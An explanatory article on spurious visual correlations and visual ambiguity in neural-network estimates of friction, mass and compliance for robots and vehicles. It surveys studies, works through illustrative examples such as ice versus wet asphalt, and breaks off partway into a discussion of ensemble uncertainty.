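# Spurious visual correlations in learned estimates of friction, mass and contact properties

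## What a camera image can reveal about friction, mass and contact

Robots and vehicles increasingly use cameras to estimate the physical properties of things they have not yet touched, such as how slippery a road is, how much a bottle weighs, or how far a cushion will give under a gripper. The estimator is usually a neural network that takes an image and returns a number or a label. Because a camera measures only light, the estimator can infer a property only as far as that property shows in how the thing looks.

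Wet asphalt and clear ice can look very similar in a camera image, but they give a tyre very different amounts of grip. Black ice is a thin layer that freezes without the trapped air that makes other ice look chalky, as Handwerk explains in *What is black ice?* (2026), so a driver sees the dark asphalt through it. A patch may look slightly shinier or wetter than the surrounding road, but drivers cannot count on spotting every one. Tribonet, a website on friction and wear, gives a friction coefficient of 0.6 for wet asphalt. HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a hobby engineering page that is good enough for orders of magnitude, gives 0.10 for ice. An estimator in a car has to return a figure from an image of the road ahead early enough for the car to slow down before its wheels reach the patch. If it returns 0.6 for an icy road, the car's controller will be using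 a friction coefficient about six times too high.

### Four properties and their causes

The friction coefficient, written μ, is the ratio of the largest friction force between two surfaces to the force pressing them together:

μ = largest friction force ÷ pressing force

If a box presses on the floor with 100 newtons and starts to slide under a sideways push of 40 newtons, its friction coefficient (μ) on that floor is 0.4. The coefficient would differ on another floor because it depends on both surfaces. *Friction and wear*, from STLE, a society of friction engineers, calls it a property of the system, not of the material, and says it can vary by orders of magnitude between systems. For dry steel on steel, μ is between 0.4 and 0.8, but a dry lubricant film can lower it to 0.03.

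A camera can record some of what determines μ, such as the material of the ground, its coarser texture, its gloss, and any puddles or snow cover. *Tire–Road Interaction* (2025), a review of the friction between tyres and roads, also lists the rubber compound, tread, inflation pressure and temperature, alongside road texture, water, ice and dust. A camera pointed at the road does not capture the tyre. According to BSI's *Road vehicles: measurement of road surface friction*, a measured friction value changes whenever the weather, or the wear, age or contamination of the surface, changes significantly. A friction label on a photograph of a road therefore describes one tyre on that road on one day. Finnish road-weather data, which *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) uses to plan routes, contain friction values from 0.09 to 0.82. The same paper notes that a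 thin layer of ice can be more dangerous than a thick one because it is harder to detect.

A camera image can show an object's size, shape and apparent material, which all affect its mass, but not its contents, the thickness of its walls or whatever else lies under the surface. According to the survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), estimators typically combine visible size with the usual weight of that category of object and with learned links between appearance and weight, and they do better in a restricted domain than in the open world. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The bottle looks the same to a colour camera in both cases until rice comes out.

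Metals pose the same problem without any container. Aluminium looks much like steel but is far lighter, an example given by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *DensePhysNet*, which describes a system that learns about objects by sliding them and knocking them together. The paper tests the problem in a simulation with three kinds of object designed to look identical. "Plastic" and "wood" had the same range of mass but different friction, while "metal" had the friction of plastic and a larger mass. A simple classifier using features from still images named the material correctly 34% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With features the system had learned over a series of slides and collisions, accuracy was 88%. The images were depth images, which record distance but not colour, so the experiment does not show that a colour photograph of real wood and real plastic would be equally uninformative.

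Stiffness is the force needed to deform an object by a given amount; its opposite is compliance, or softness. A still image shows mainly an object's apparent material and shape, and people infer a lot from both. Schmidt, Fleming and Valsecchi (2020) found in *Softness and weight from shape* that more numerous and more pointed spikes made an object look harder and heavier. Video of something pressing into the object is more informative. Ujitoko and Kawabe (2022) showed observers such clips in *Perceptual judgments for the softness of materials under indentation*. The observers rated more compliant materials as softer, although the depth and speed of the indentation also affected their ratings. Wall thickness again matters, as do internal cavities, and both are hidden from the camera. In a related experiment, *Visual estimation of the force applied by another person*, the researchers varied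 the compliance of three test materials by giving them internal holes of different sizes.

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), a paper on off-road robots, defines traction as the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commanded, which is narrower than the everyday sense of grip. A robot that commands two metres per second and moves at one has a traction of 0.5. A camera can show slope and vegetation type from a distance, but not how the stems will bend, tangle or slip under a particular robot. Cai and colleagues report that patches of vegetation that look alike can give quite different traction.

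Designers have to make assumptions about physical properties that a camera image does not show. *Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* (2026) predicts from images where and how hard objects press on each other. It assumes that every object is solid throughout and has uniform density, and it fixes the friction coefficients in advance. These assumptions explain the paper's stated limitation that predictions may get worse when an object's centre of mass is far from its middle or when the real friction differs from the assumed value.

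### Shortcuts and visual ambiguity

A wrong estimate from a camera can have two quite different origins, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

Suppose that a developer trains a road-friction estimator on winter photographs in which every icy road has visible frost and a snowy verge, and every road with good grip has a green one. The network can lower its error by learning what frost looks like or, more easily, by detecting white verges. If it learns the verges, it will do well on more photographs from the same collection but report good grip on a frosted road with no snow beside it. The model has then learned a shortcut, because it relied on the verges, which merely coincided with grip in training, when the frost was a usable cue. The link between verge and friction is a spurious correlation. The term shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos,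 Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions such as the real world.

The image of the rice bottle, however, contains no cue that shows whether the bottle is full or empty. This is visual ambiguity, where two scenes look the same on camera but have different physical properties.

Training can fix a shortcut when the image contains enough information for a better rule. A network can use the frost to estimate friction, and a developer who changes the data or the training objective may get it to learn to do so. The image of the bottle, however, doesn't show whether the bottle is full. A network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so it cannot be right about both a full bottle and an empty one that look identical, regardless of its size or how many bottles it was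 trained on. At best, it can output a probability that matches how often bottles with that appearance are full.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy problem in which a hidden coin determines what happens in situation B, but all the data come from situation A, where the coin has no influence. A million more observations of A would not reduce the uncertainty about B, while one observation of B would remove it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that no training data can remove, uncertainty that more of the same data can remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. The paper does not discuss shortcuts, but the snowy verge fits the third category well. As long as snow and ice always occur together in the collection, showing which of them matters requires different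 photographs, such as icy roads between green verges, rather than more of the same sort.

Uncertainty is aleatoric when the input lacks the necessary information, so that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it, and epistemic when it comes from too little relevant data. Cai and colleagues count look-alike terrain as aleatoric and unfamiliar terrain as epistemic. Adding a further measurement to the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, points out, so the common gloss "irreducible" is slightly too strong. For example, a full bottle and an empty one can look the same in an image, but lifting them reveals the difference. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the measurements that help: force during a lift for mass, deformation under load for compliance, and motion during controlled contact for friction.

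Some black ice reflects headlights differently from the road around it, and an estimator that ignores the reflection and relies on the verge has learned a shortcut. Other patches may look the same as water to the camera, in which case no estimator will do well. A different viewing angle or a better lens can make the same patch distinguishable. Bridges ice over readily because cold air flows beneath the deck, so a model that lowers its friction estimate on a bridge is using a link with a physical cause, which should hold on new roads too. Using this link makes a correct estimate more likely, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular bridge is icy on a given morning.

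A single error therefore does not reveal its own origin. One has to know whether anyone, given the same image, could have done better.

### How well people judge friction by eye

Brandão, Hashimoto and Takanishi, in *Friction from Vision* (2016), compared people with simple algorithms at estimating friction from images. They took a humanoid robot's foot to 43 places, mostly outdoors, covering 14 materials from asphalt to mud. At each place they pulled the foot with a spring scale until it moved, about ten times, then calculated the friction coefficient μ and photographed the surface. Twelve engineering students then handled the foot, tried it on their desks, and rated from the photographs how slippery each surface would be if they wore such feet as shoes. The algorithms predicted μ for the same places. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in μ for each method.

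| Basis of the prediction | Typical error in μ |
|---|---|
| The same average value for every image | 0.194 |
| One student's rating (averaged over students) | 0.187 |
| Mean rating of all 12 students | 0.186 |
| Brightest shading in the image, a stand-in for gloss | 0.187 |
| Strength of fine brightness changes, a stand-in for roughness | 0.180 |
| How strongly Wikipedia text associates the material's name with words like "slippery" | 0.170 |
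| Average measured μ of other images with the same material label | 0.137 |

The students' estimates were barely more accurate than guessing the same value every time, and pooling them hardly helped. Knowing the name of the material helped far more, even when the only other source was an encyclopedia.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students. The material averages came from measurements with that same foot, and the algorithm received the correct material label, whereas image classifiers of the time identified the material correctly about 70% of the time. The set is also small, with 43 images and only one each of cobble, leaves, mud and stone. Still, the material was visible in the photographs, so visual ambiguity does not explain all of the students' error.

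A larger set of 96 images shows more clearly what the students relied on. For these images, 14 students rated how slippery each surface would be in their ordinary shoes, but nobody measured friction. Material predicted the ratings best. Students rated carpet as the least slippery, and granite, tile and wood as more slippery than concrete, fabric, metal or stone. Glossier surfaces also got lower friction ratings overall (a correlation of −0.34), but within single materials the link was significant only for granite and marble, where it was strong (−0.78). Brandão and colleagues suggest that people use shine only for materials where it might predict friction. *Touch influences perceived gloss* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2016) reports a similar association in experiments where objects that felt slippery looked glossier to participants, as if the two normally went together.

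These cues often failed to predict how slippery a surface was for the robot's foot. Glossy wood was not slippery, because the sole had an anti-slip sheet. Mud was sticky, although most students expected it to be slippery. Leaves slid easily despite having the busy texture of a rough surface. Wet concrete was among the most slippery surfaces in the set, but it showed no bright reflections that the shading algorithm could detect. Marble gripped well when clean but not when dusty. Brandão and colleagues concluded that recognising the material is probably the safest basis for an estimate, provided that something also detects water, oil, dust or leaves on top of it.

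People also let weight influence their judgements of friction when it should not. Karimpur, Wolf and Fiehler (2024), in *The (Un)ideal Physicist*, asked 79 adults how far a wooden board could tilt before a cube on it would start to slide. Weight does not change the correct answer, because a heavier cube presses harder on the board and pulls harder down the slope in the same proportion. The cubes had cardboard or foam rubber underneath, with a μ of about 0.30 or 0.40 and slipping angles of about 17° and 21°, and each came in a lighter and a heavier version. One group pushed the cubes, lifted them, or did both. Two other groups watched the experimenter pull and lift them with a spring scale, live or on video. No group judged photographs, so the study is evidence about how people combine physical cues, not about what images contain.

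In eight of the nine combinations of group and task, participants gave larger angles for the heavier cubes. After lifting alone, their estimates followed weight and showed no reliable effect of friction. Pushing and lifting together gave participants enough information to separate weight from friction, but they still did not discount weight. Those who had only watched both actions on video showed no reliable response to friction. Karimpur and colleagues think people form a weighted average of what they have felt or seen. A heavier object does take more force to move on a level table, and a rule of thumb learned there would produce this error on a slope.

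## How estimators learn to read physical properties from appearance

Training a friction estimator requires images paired with friction values. Photographs of the ground are plentiful, but they come without a friction coefficient (μ), and measuring one means pulling a foot or a wheel across the surface with a force gauge. Developers of terrain estimators have dealt with this shortage in three ways, each of which introduces its own spurious correlations between appearance and friction. Some train a network to recognise materials and look up the friction of each one in a table. Others let a robot walk over the ground, estimate friction from the movement of its joints, and assign the result to the pixels that show where it walked. The most recent approach starts in a driving simulator and uses a physics model to infer the friction that would explain the vehicle's motion.

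### Looking up friction by material

Brandão, Minami Shiguematsu and colleagues (2017), in *Material Recognition CNNs and Hierarchical Planning for Biped Robot Locomotion*, built a system that looks up friction by material for a human-sized walking robot. Their network gives every pixel a probability for each of 14 classes, such as asphalt, grass, wood and sky. They trained it on 60% of 7,791 labelled photographs from two public collections. To get the friction values, they loaded the robot's foot with 1.5 kg and measured the largest friction force five times on each of at least three surfaces per material. Grass averaged 0.53, asphalt 0.74, wood 0.88 and ceramic 0.97. They assigned zero to sand, snow, water, cloth and paper without measuring them, because the robot could not walk on them safely.

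The system combines the two parts in a weighted sum over the materials:

p(μ | image) = Σ p(μ | material) × P(material | image)

A pixel that is 70% likely to be wood and 30% likely to be cloth gets a friction distribution with one peak near 0.88 and another at zero. The planner uses a cautious value that the real friction should exceed with 95% probability. In a laboratory test on a floor of wood and tile-like material, the cautious value was 0.1 for the wood, which had a measured coefficient of 0.84, and 0.4 for the tile-like material, which measured 1.00. The robot stepped on the wood as little as it could. When the researchers laid a T-shirt on the tiles, it planned a detour that took 63 seconds instead of 60.

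On the test photographs, the network was right 79% of the time overall, but its average accuracy per class was only 48%. Some materials were rare in the collection, and sand appeared in only 46 images. Typical mistakes included labelling white walls as sky or metal, and hard snow as rock. The table gives rock a friction of 0.80, so if the network confidently labels hard snow as rock, forbidden ground is treated as having good grip.

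A spurious correlation can enter through the recogniser or through the table. Nobody took the public photographs to separate materials from their surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows by the grass around them, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. A material recogniser could likewise learn to label pale, even areas indoors as tile. The white walls labelled as sky are consistent with a network that relies on colour, although a few errors don't prove that it does.

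The table has a different weakness, because the link between a material and its friction is itself only a correlation. Brandão and colleagues measured it on dry surfaces with one foot. They recommend treating "dry metal" and "wet metal" as separate materials, since a single label would cover two quite different ranges of friction. They also warn that a confident mistake by the network, such as mistaking the floor for water, can leave the planner with no route.

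In *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots using Vision Language Models*, Peng, Baek and colleagues (2024) later replaced the trained recogniser with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text. For each camera image, their system searches a small library for the closest matches. The library holds 129 photographs of 43 surfaces with measured friction, and 94 written entries, such as a friction coefficient of 0.44 for wrought iron on wrought iron. GPT-4o receives the image and the matches and returns a friction estimate, so nobody has to train a new network.

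This method was slightly less accurate on the photographs than a vision transformer, a common type of image network, that Peng and colleagues trained on the same collection. But the transformer did worse when they put substances such as oil or water on a surface. It rated an oily surface as grippier than a dry one, whereas GPT-4o lowered its estimates. They attribute the difference to context that a network trained on a few photographs lacks. They tested only eight pictures and report no measured friction for them, so the result shows the direction of the change but not the accuracy of the estimates.

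General knowledge can also mislead, as it would have with the glossy wood that gripped well under an anti-slip sole. A search by overall similarity might also match a wet floor to a dry one. Peng and colleagues list the delay of about five seconds per estimate and the lack of a large friction dataset as limitations. Their estimates also varied between attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.18 around a mean of 0.59 for grass. A small two-wheeled test robot that adjusted its motion to the estimate still completed all 17 runs. A standard controller with no friction estimate completed 12 of 14 runs and failed both of its runs on the most slippery surface.

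### Labels from a robot's own steps

A robot can also label its own images. In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) first trained a network in simulation, where the true friction is known, to estimate friction from proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own joints and movement. The network then estimated the friction under a four-legged robot as it walked on real ground. Software located each spot on the robot's path in the camera images and labelled those pixels with the friction estimated there.

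A robot that walks well rarely slips, and friction is hard to estimate when nothing slips. Margolis and colleagues found that a better walking controller could make the friction estimates worse. They therefore rewarded the controller in simulation for making friction easy to estimate, and it learned to drag or swipe a foot along the ground. This cut the estimation error from 1.00 to 0.47 on the measure they used for training.

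The robot then collected fifteen minutes of data on grass, gravel, dirt, pavement and stairs. The researchers added a linear head to an image network that others had already trained. This head is a single layer that sorts each image patch into one of 20 friction ranges. Little data was needed because only this layer had to be trained. The table shows the average friction coefficients for four surfaces.

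| Surface | Force gauge | Joints, ordinary gait | Joints, foot-swiping gait | Camera, training images | Camera, drone images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.45 | 2.58 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| Pavement | 0.89 | 2.42 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Gravel | 0.74 | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Dirt | 0.63 | 2.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

The camera-based estimator learns from joint-based estimates and reproduces their errors. Even with the foot-swiping gait, the joint estimates were 22% to 52% too high, and the camera estimates were also too high on every surface. Margolis and colleagues report that the joint estimates rank the surfaces correctly, but the average estimates for dirt and gravel are the same. On the training images, the camera estimates are slightly lower for gravel than for dirt, the reverse of the force gauge measurements.

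The drone images show that the estimator works with a different camera and a view from above. For a route-planning test, however, the researchers flew the drone over the same environment in which they had trained the estimator, so a network that had learned only to associate green with high friction there would also have passed.

That rule would fail on a different robot. Grass had the highest friction of the four surfaces under this robot's foot, but the lowest of all the materials Brandão and colleagues measured with theirs. The two teams used different equipment and lawns, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they ranked grass and paved ground in opposite orders.

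Margolis and colleagues state that their method assumes terrains with different properties look different. They point out that rain can turn a grassy field muddy without changing how it looks. They therefore see an advantage in training the estimator on recent data gathered where the robot will work. Those data also contain any chance correlations between colour and good grip at that place on that day.

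Chen, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision*, took up the idea a year later but dropped the special gait, because probing motions stop a robot from moving freely. Their joint-based estimator learned from 18.3 hours of simulated walking and estimates friction and stiffness separately for each foot. On a friction scale from 0 to 1, it was off by 0.15 on average. It cannot distinguish values above about 0.6, because the feet don't slip on ground with that much grip. On simulated ground with a friction of 0.95, it returned about 0.6. The labels it provides for the camera images are therefore more informative about slippery ground than about ground with good grip.

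The camera network trains while the robot is operating. In one experiment, the robot walked over a water-covered whiteboard on a floor with good grip, and the network learned from 22 images. To find the correct friction values, the researchers replayed short stretches of the robot's motion in simulation at ten friction levels. The best matches were 0 to 0.2 for the whiteboard and 0.3 to 1.0 for the floor. The camera estimates fell outside the whiteboard's range by 0.03 on average and almost never fell outside the floor's, but the floor's range is wide enough to make that easy.

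The wet whiteboard was also white, smooth and rectangular, and any of these features would have distinguished it from the floor. The experiment shows that a network can learn from very few images to assign low friction to a recognisable object, but not that the network detected the water. Including a dry whiteboard beside the wet one would have tested that.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "how it looks does not uniquely determine how it feels", so they keep training the network during a mission. If the robot steps on a dry whiteboard, the new labels can correct the estimate, but only after the step. The system also masks out pixels, such as sky and trees, that look unlike the places where the robot has stepped. This helps with out-of-distribution inputs, but it would not exclude a familiar floor that has become slippery without looking different. The researchers also report that the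 friction estimates fluctuated when the robot stood still, and that the system misjudged the stiffness of a foam board 5 cm thick.

### A physics model in the training loop

In *AnyNav*, Fu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) estimate friction for four-wheeled off-road vehicles. They object to looking friction up by material because real terrain varies continuously and doesn't always fit a fixed list of classes. Their network takes a colour image of the ground from above and a height map, and predicts four numbers that describe how friction changes as a wheel slides faster: the friction before sliding, the friction in a full slide, the sliding speed that separates the two, and a resistance that grows with speed.

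The network first learned from simulated driving, which was part of an 18.9-hour dataset covering three vehicles and six environments. Some of the driving deliberately included drifting and full throttle, because a wheel has to slip before its motion reveals much about friction. For each moment, a physics model uses the predicted friction, the slope and the vehicle's mass to calculate the force at each wheel and then the resulting acceleration. Training adjusts the network until the calculated acceleration matches the recorded one. A second training term uses the simulator's labels to pull the predicted friction towards a typical value for each type of terrain.

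Real ground has no such labels, so the software searches for the friction values that best explain the recorded motion, allowing for noisy wheel-speed readings and the vehicle's unknown mass distribution. It then trains the network to predict those values from the images, and repeats both steps. The researchers collected 1.2 hours of driving with one robot and 4.1 hours with another, and used an existing dataset from an all-terrain vehicle.

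Fu and colleagues had no true friction values for real terrain, so they judged the estimates mainly by how well those estimates predicted the vehicle's path. On the three real vehicles, the error was 21% to 52% lower than with the best competing method. Adapting the network to real driving roughly halved the error on the all-terrain vehicle, from 0.675 to 0.310, but made little difference on the smaller robot, where the error fell from 0.117 to 0.107.

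They also tested navigation in two simulated landscapes held out of training, with 50 tasks in each. Given a complete map, the vehicle reached its goal in 100% of tasks in one landscape and 94% in the other. With a planner that assumed a friction of 0.5 everywhere, it succeeded in 82% and 92%. In the second landscape, the vehicle therefore completed only one more task with the friction estimates, although its successful trips were faster. Multiplying the estimates by 1.5 lowered success to 86% and 74%, while halving them mostly slowed the vehicle. When the vehicle had to build its map as it drove, it succeeded in 74% and 85% of tasks.

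In a test on real slopes, the researchers predicted the steepest angle a small vehicle could climb. They used friction values fitted to three to five minutes of driving on each surface, not visual estimates. The predictions were close to the measured angles. For rubber tyres on a board covered in shampoo, they predicted 16.4° and measured 15°. These results support the method that produces the labels, but don't show whether the camera network can predict them.

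In the slope test, friction also depended strongly on the tyre. On cardboard, the predicted limit was 39.7° with rubber tyres and 11.1° with plastic ones, or friction coefficients of about 0.83 and 0.20. A camera network trained with rubber tyres would therefore estimate about four times the correct value after a change to plastic.

The physics model restricts which friction values are plausible, but not which image features the network uses to predict them. If a simulator drew all its ice in the same pale blue, a network that detected pale blue would predict the right forces and have a low training error. The typical values could strengthen this link between color and friction, because they give every patch of the same terrain type the same target. Real driving can correct the link, but only where the vehicle crosses ground that doesn't fit it.

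Fu and colleagues say that their estimator may fail on terrains that look nearly identical but behave differently, and suggest adding thermal or infrared cameras. They also note that the system does not model the uncertainty in its friction estimates, so the planner gets a single value even where the image is consistent with several.

### How one site ties colour to friction

A robot that labels its own images learns only about the places it visits, in the conditions at the time. The season, weather and soil moisture hardly change over fifteen minutes of data collection. If the only dirt path is pale, dry and loose and the only lawn is green and firm, colour predicts friction almost perfectly in that data. A few months later, the lawn may be brown, or rain may have darkened the path and packed it down. Thousands of labelled pixels from one path share the same soil and weather, so they provide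 little more evidence of how colour relates to friction than a single observation would.

Collecting data at several sites helps less when each site has a distinctive appearance. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A terrain network could similarly recognise a site by its soil colour and return the site's average friction. The usual test on a randomly held-out part of the data would not reveal this, because the same sites appear in both the training and test data. The same problem could also affect road friction datasets.

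The following example uses invented numbers to show how a change in one cue can be enough to mislead an estimator. Suppose an estimator has to distinguish slippery surfaces from grippy ones, and the two are equally common. In training, colour indicates the correct surface type in 95% of cases and gloss in 80%. For a given surface type, the two cues err independently. At a new site, gloss is still right 80% of the time, but colour is right only half the time.

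| Which cues are right | Share of training cases | Share of cases at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 40% |
| Colour only | 19% | 10% |
| Gloss only | 4% | 40% |
| Neither | 1% | 10% |

The best way to combine the cues is to give each a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right:

- colour: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94
- gloss: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39

When the cues disagree, the combined rule always follows colour because colour has the larger weight. It therefore gives the same answers as colour alone and is right in 95% of the training cases. At the new site, its accuracy falls to 50%, although gloss alone would still achieve 80%. The fall can be much steeper in practice, as with one vision-only model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 18% on visually deceptive objects.

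The estimator's confidence is also wrong at the new site. When the cues disagree, the weights imply an 83% chance that colour is right. That was true in training, but at the new site colour is right in only 20% of these cases. A planner that relied on this confidence would have no warning that the estimates were unreliable.

Any method that maximises accuracy on the training cases would rely on colour in this example, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. As with the snowy verges, the remedy is either data in which colour does not predict friction or a training method, such as reweighting or randomisation, that weakens the link between them.

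### Why networks favour easier cues

The example treats colour and gloss as equally easy to detect, but in a real network, how easily a feature can be detected matters separately from how accurately it predicts the label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes two terms for this from Hermann and colleagues (2024). A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it gives the right label, which is 0.95 for colour in the example. Its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it, and there is no agreed formula for this. Colour is probably more available than gloss, because a network can get colour by averaging a few pixels, but to detect gloss it has to distinguish a highlight from a patch of pale material.

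In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared this tendency to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten words they use often. They attributed it partly to the usual training objective for classification, which puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once a simple cue works. The linear head that Margolis and colleagues added is trained with this type of objective.

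In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that stochastic gradient descent prioritizes a shortcut when training a simple two-layer non-linear network. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s, and the correct label depends on whether the first two entries are equal. This rule is always right, but neither entry is useful alone. The third entry agrees with the label in most examples and is useful by itself, so it serves as the shortcut. Friction can also depend on combinations of features, for instance if shine indicates a slippery surface on marble but not on treated wood.

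The proof follows the network's weights through training. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first and soon exceeds all the others. By then the network classifies most examples correctly and with a wide margin, so its errors are small and learning slows down, which keeps the correct rule suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

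The result applies when the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer. If the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. For a terrain estimator, this suggests that a steady share of pale ground with good grip would help even if most pale ground in the data were slippery. However, the proof covers a two-layer network on artificial strings, which is very different from a camera system, so developers cannot use it to determine how many such examples are enough.

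A cue's strength in the image also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model with one reliable feature and one spurious one. The course of learning changes when

spurious strength × (2 × agreement rate − 1) > reliable strength

where the agreement rate is how often the spurious feature matches the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the reliable one to satisfy the condition. At 80%, it has to be about 1.7 times as strong. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a similar change in an experiment with handwritten digits and a single misleading pixel. While the pixel was faint, standard training favoured the digit, but as the pixel got brighter, the advantage passed to the pixel. A colour that fills half the image may likewise win over a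 faint highlight that is more reliable.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which non-linear networks, especially deep ones, relied more on easily available features. The theory predicts no such bias for linear models, so the linear head of Margolis and colleagues should follow the more predictive cue, as in the colour and gloss example. But it can use only the features that the existing image network supplies, and earlier training on other tasks has already determined how prominent each of them is.

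AnyNav trains its whole image network on friction, so a shortcut can form in more of its layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that shortcuts affect all layers. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers by losing the useful one. If the same happens in a terrain network, replacing only its last layer may not recover a cue such as gloss that earlier layers have lost.

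The amount of data can push a network in either direction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total length = length of the rule + number of examples × extra length per example due to the rule's errors

A simple rule has a short description but needs extra bits for every example it predicts badly. Suppose a gloss rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a colour rule but saves half a bit per example (again, invented figures). The colour rule gives the shorter total up to 2,000 examples, and the gloss rule after that. More examples favour the gloss rule only if gloss predicts the training labels better than colour does, which it did not in the example above.

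With still more data, an even more complicated rule can become worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits that also contained a misleading colour and small watermarks specific to each image source. Their theory predicts that a network with enough data will learn to use the watermarks, which improves its predictions for known sources but can fail on a new one. They report that the networks came to rely on the features in the predicted order. For terrain, 22 images or fifteen minutes of walking would favour a simple colour rule, while many hours of driving at the same few sites could teach a network to recognise each site and recall its grip.

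## When one image fits two physical states

A friction estimator can be badly wrong about a road even if it has learned no shortcuts. Suppose a network is trained on unlimited photographs, each labeled with the correct friction coefficient (μ), and is flexible enough to make the best possible use of them. Some of the dark, wet-looking roads are wet asphalt and others are ice, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. The network has to return the same μ for all of them, and that value depends on the loss function used in training.

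The usual score for a numerical estimate is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true value. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived what a network learns from it. For a set of surfaces that look the same, let m be their average μ and f the network's estimate. The expected squared error then has two parts:

expected squared error = (f − m)² + variance of μ among these surfaces

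Training can change only the first part, which is zero when f equals m. The best possible network therefore returns the conditional mean E[μ | image], the average μ of all surfaces with that appearance. The variance remains in the error however well the network is trained.

Bishop points out that the average of several correct answers may not be correct. A robot arm, for example, can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but the average of the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about standard networks more than thirty years later.

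### Braking on a road that may be ice

The following numbers are illustrative. Of all the road surfaces that share a certain dark, wet look, 95% are wet asphalt with a μ of 0.6 and 5% are ice with a μ of 0.1. The best single prediction under squared error is

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

No surface in the example has this friction. The prediction's root-mean-square error is 0.109, which would look good in a test report. A network that ignored the ice and always returned 0.6 would have an error of 0.112, so this measure hardly shows whether an estimator accounts for the ice. If the network were trained on absolute error instead of squared error, it would return the median, 0.6.

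A car that brakes with all the available friction stops within

d = v² ÷ (2μg)

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The table gives the distances from 20 m/s (72 km/h), without any reaction time.

| Case | μ | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | 0.6 | 34 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 204 m |
| According to the prediction | 0.575 | 35.5 m |
| True average over all these roads | – | 42.5 m |

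On wet asphalt, the car stops 1.5 m short of the planned stopping point. On ice, it is still moving at about 18 m/s when it reaches that point.

The predicted stopping distance is also 7 m too short on average, even though 0.575 is the average friction, because stopping distance depends on 1/μ. Lowering μ from 0.6 to 0.1 adds 170 m, while raising it by the same amount, to 1.1, would save only about 15 m. This function is convex, and the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function evaluated at the average. Training the network to predict stopping distance directly would correct the average, but the network would then return 42.5 m, which is also wrong for both surfaces.

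Bishop's remedy is to have the network return a probability distribution. A mixture density network outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves, whose weighted sum is the predicted distribution. Here it could place a narrow curve with a weight of 0.95 at 0.6 and another with a weight of 0.05 at 0.1. Bishop also shows that the conditional mean of a class label is the probability of that class, so a classifier trained to choose between "wet asphalt" and "ice" would ideally return 95% and 5%. The estimator that sorted image patches into 20 friction ranges could therefore, in principle, keep both possibilities, but AnyNav can't because it outputs single values.

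The distribution also needs the right shape. A single bell curve with the correct mean (0.575) and standard deviation (0.109) would place ice more than four standard deviations below the mean. It would imply that μ is 0.1 or lower on about one road in 150,000, when the true figure is one in 20.

### Why an ensemble or a novelty detector may give no warning

Developers often estimate a network's uncertainty by training several copies, called an ensemble, from different random starting points. *JUCAL* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble. If every network is uncertain, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the input lacks the information. The paper compares this to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. If each network is confident but their answers conflict, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the training data did not determine the answer.

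Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give the standard formula for separating the two:

total uncertainty = disagreement between the networks + average uncertainty of each network

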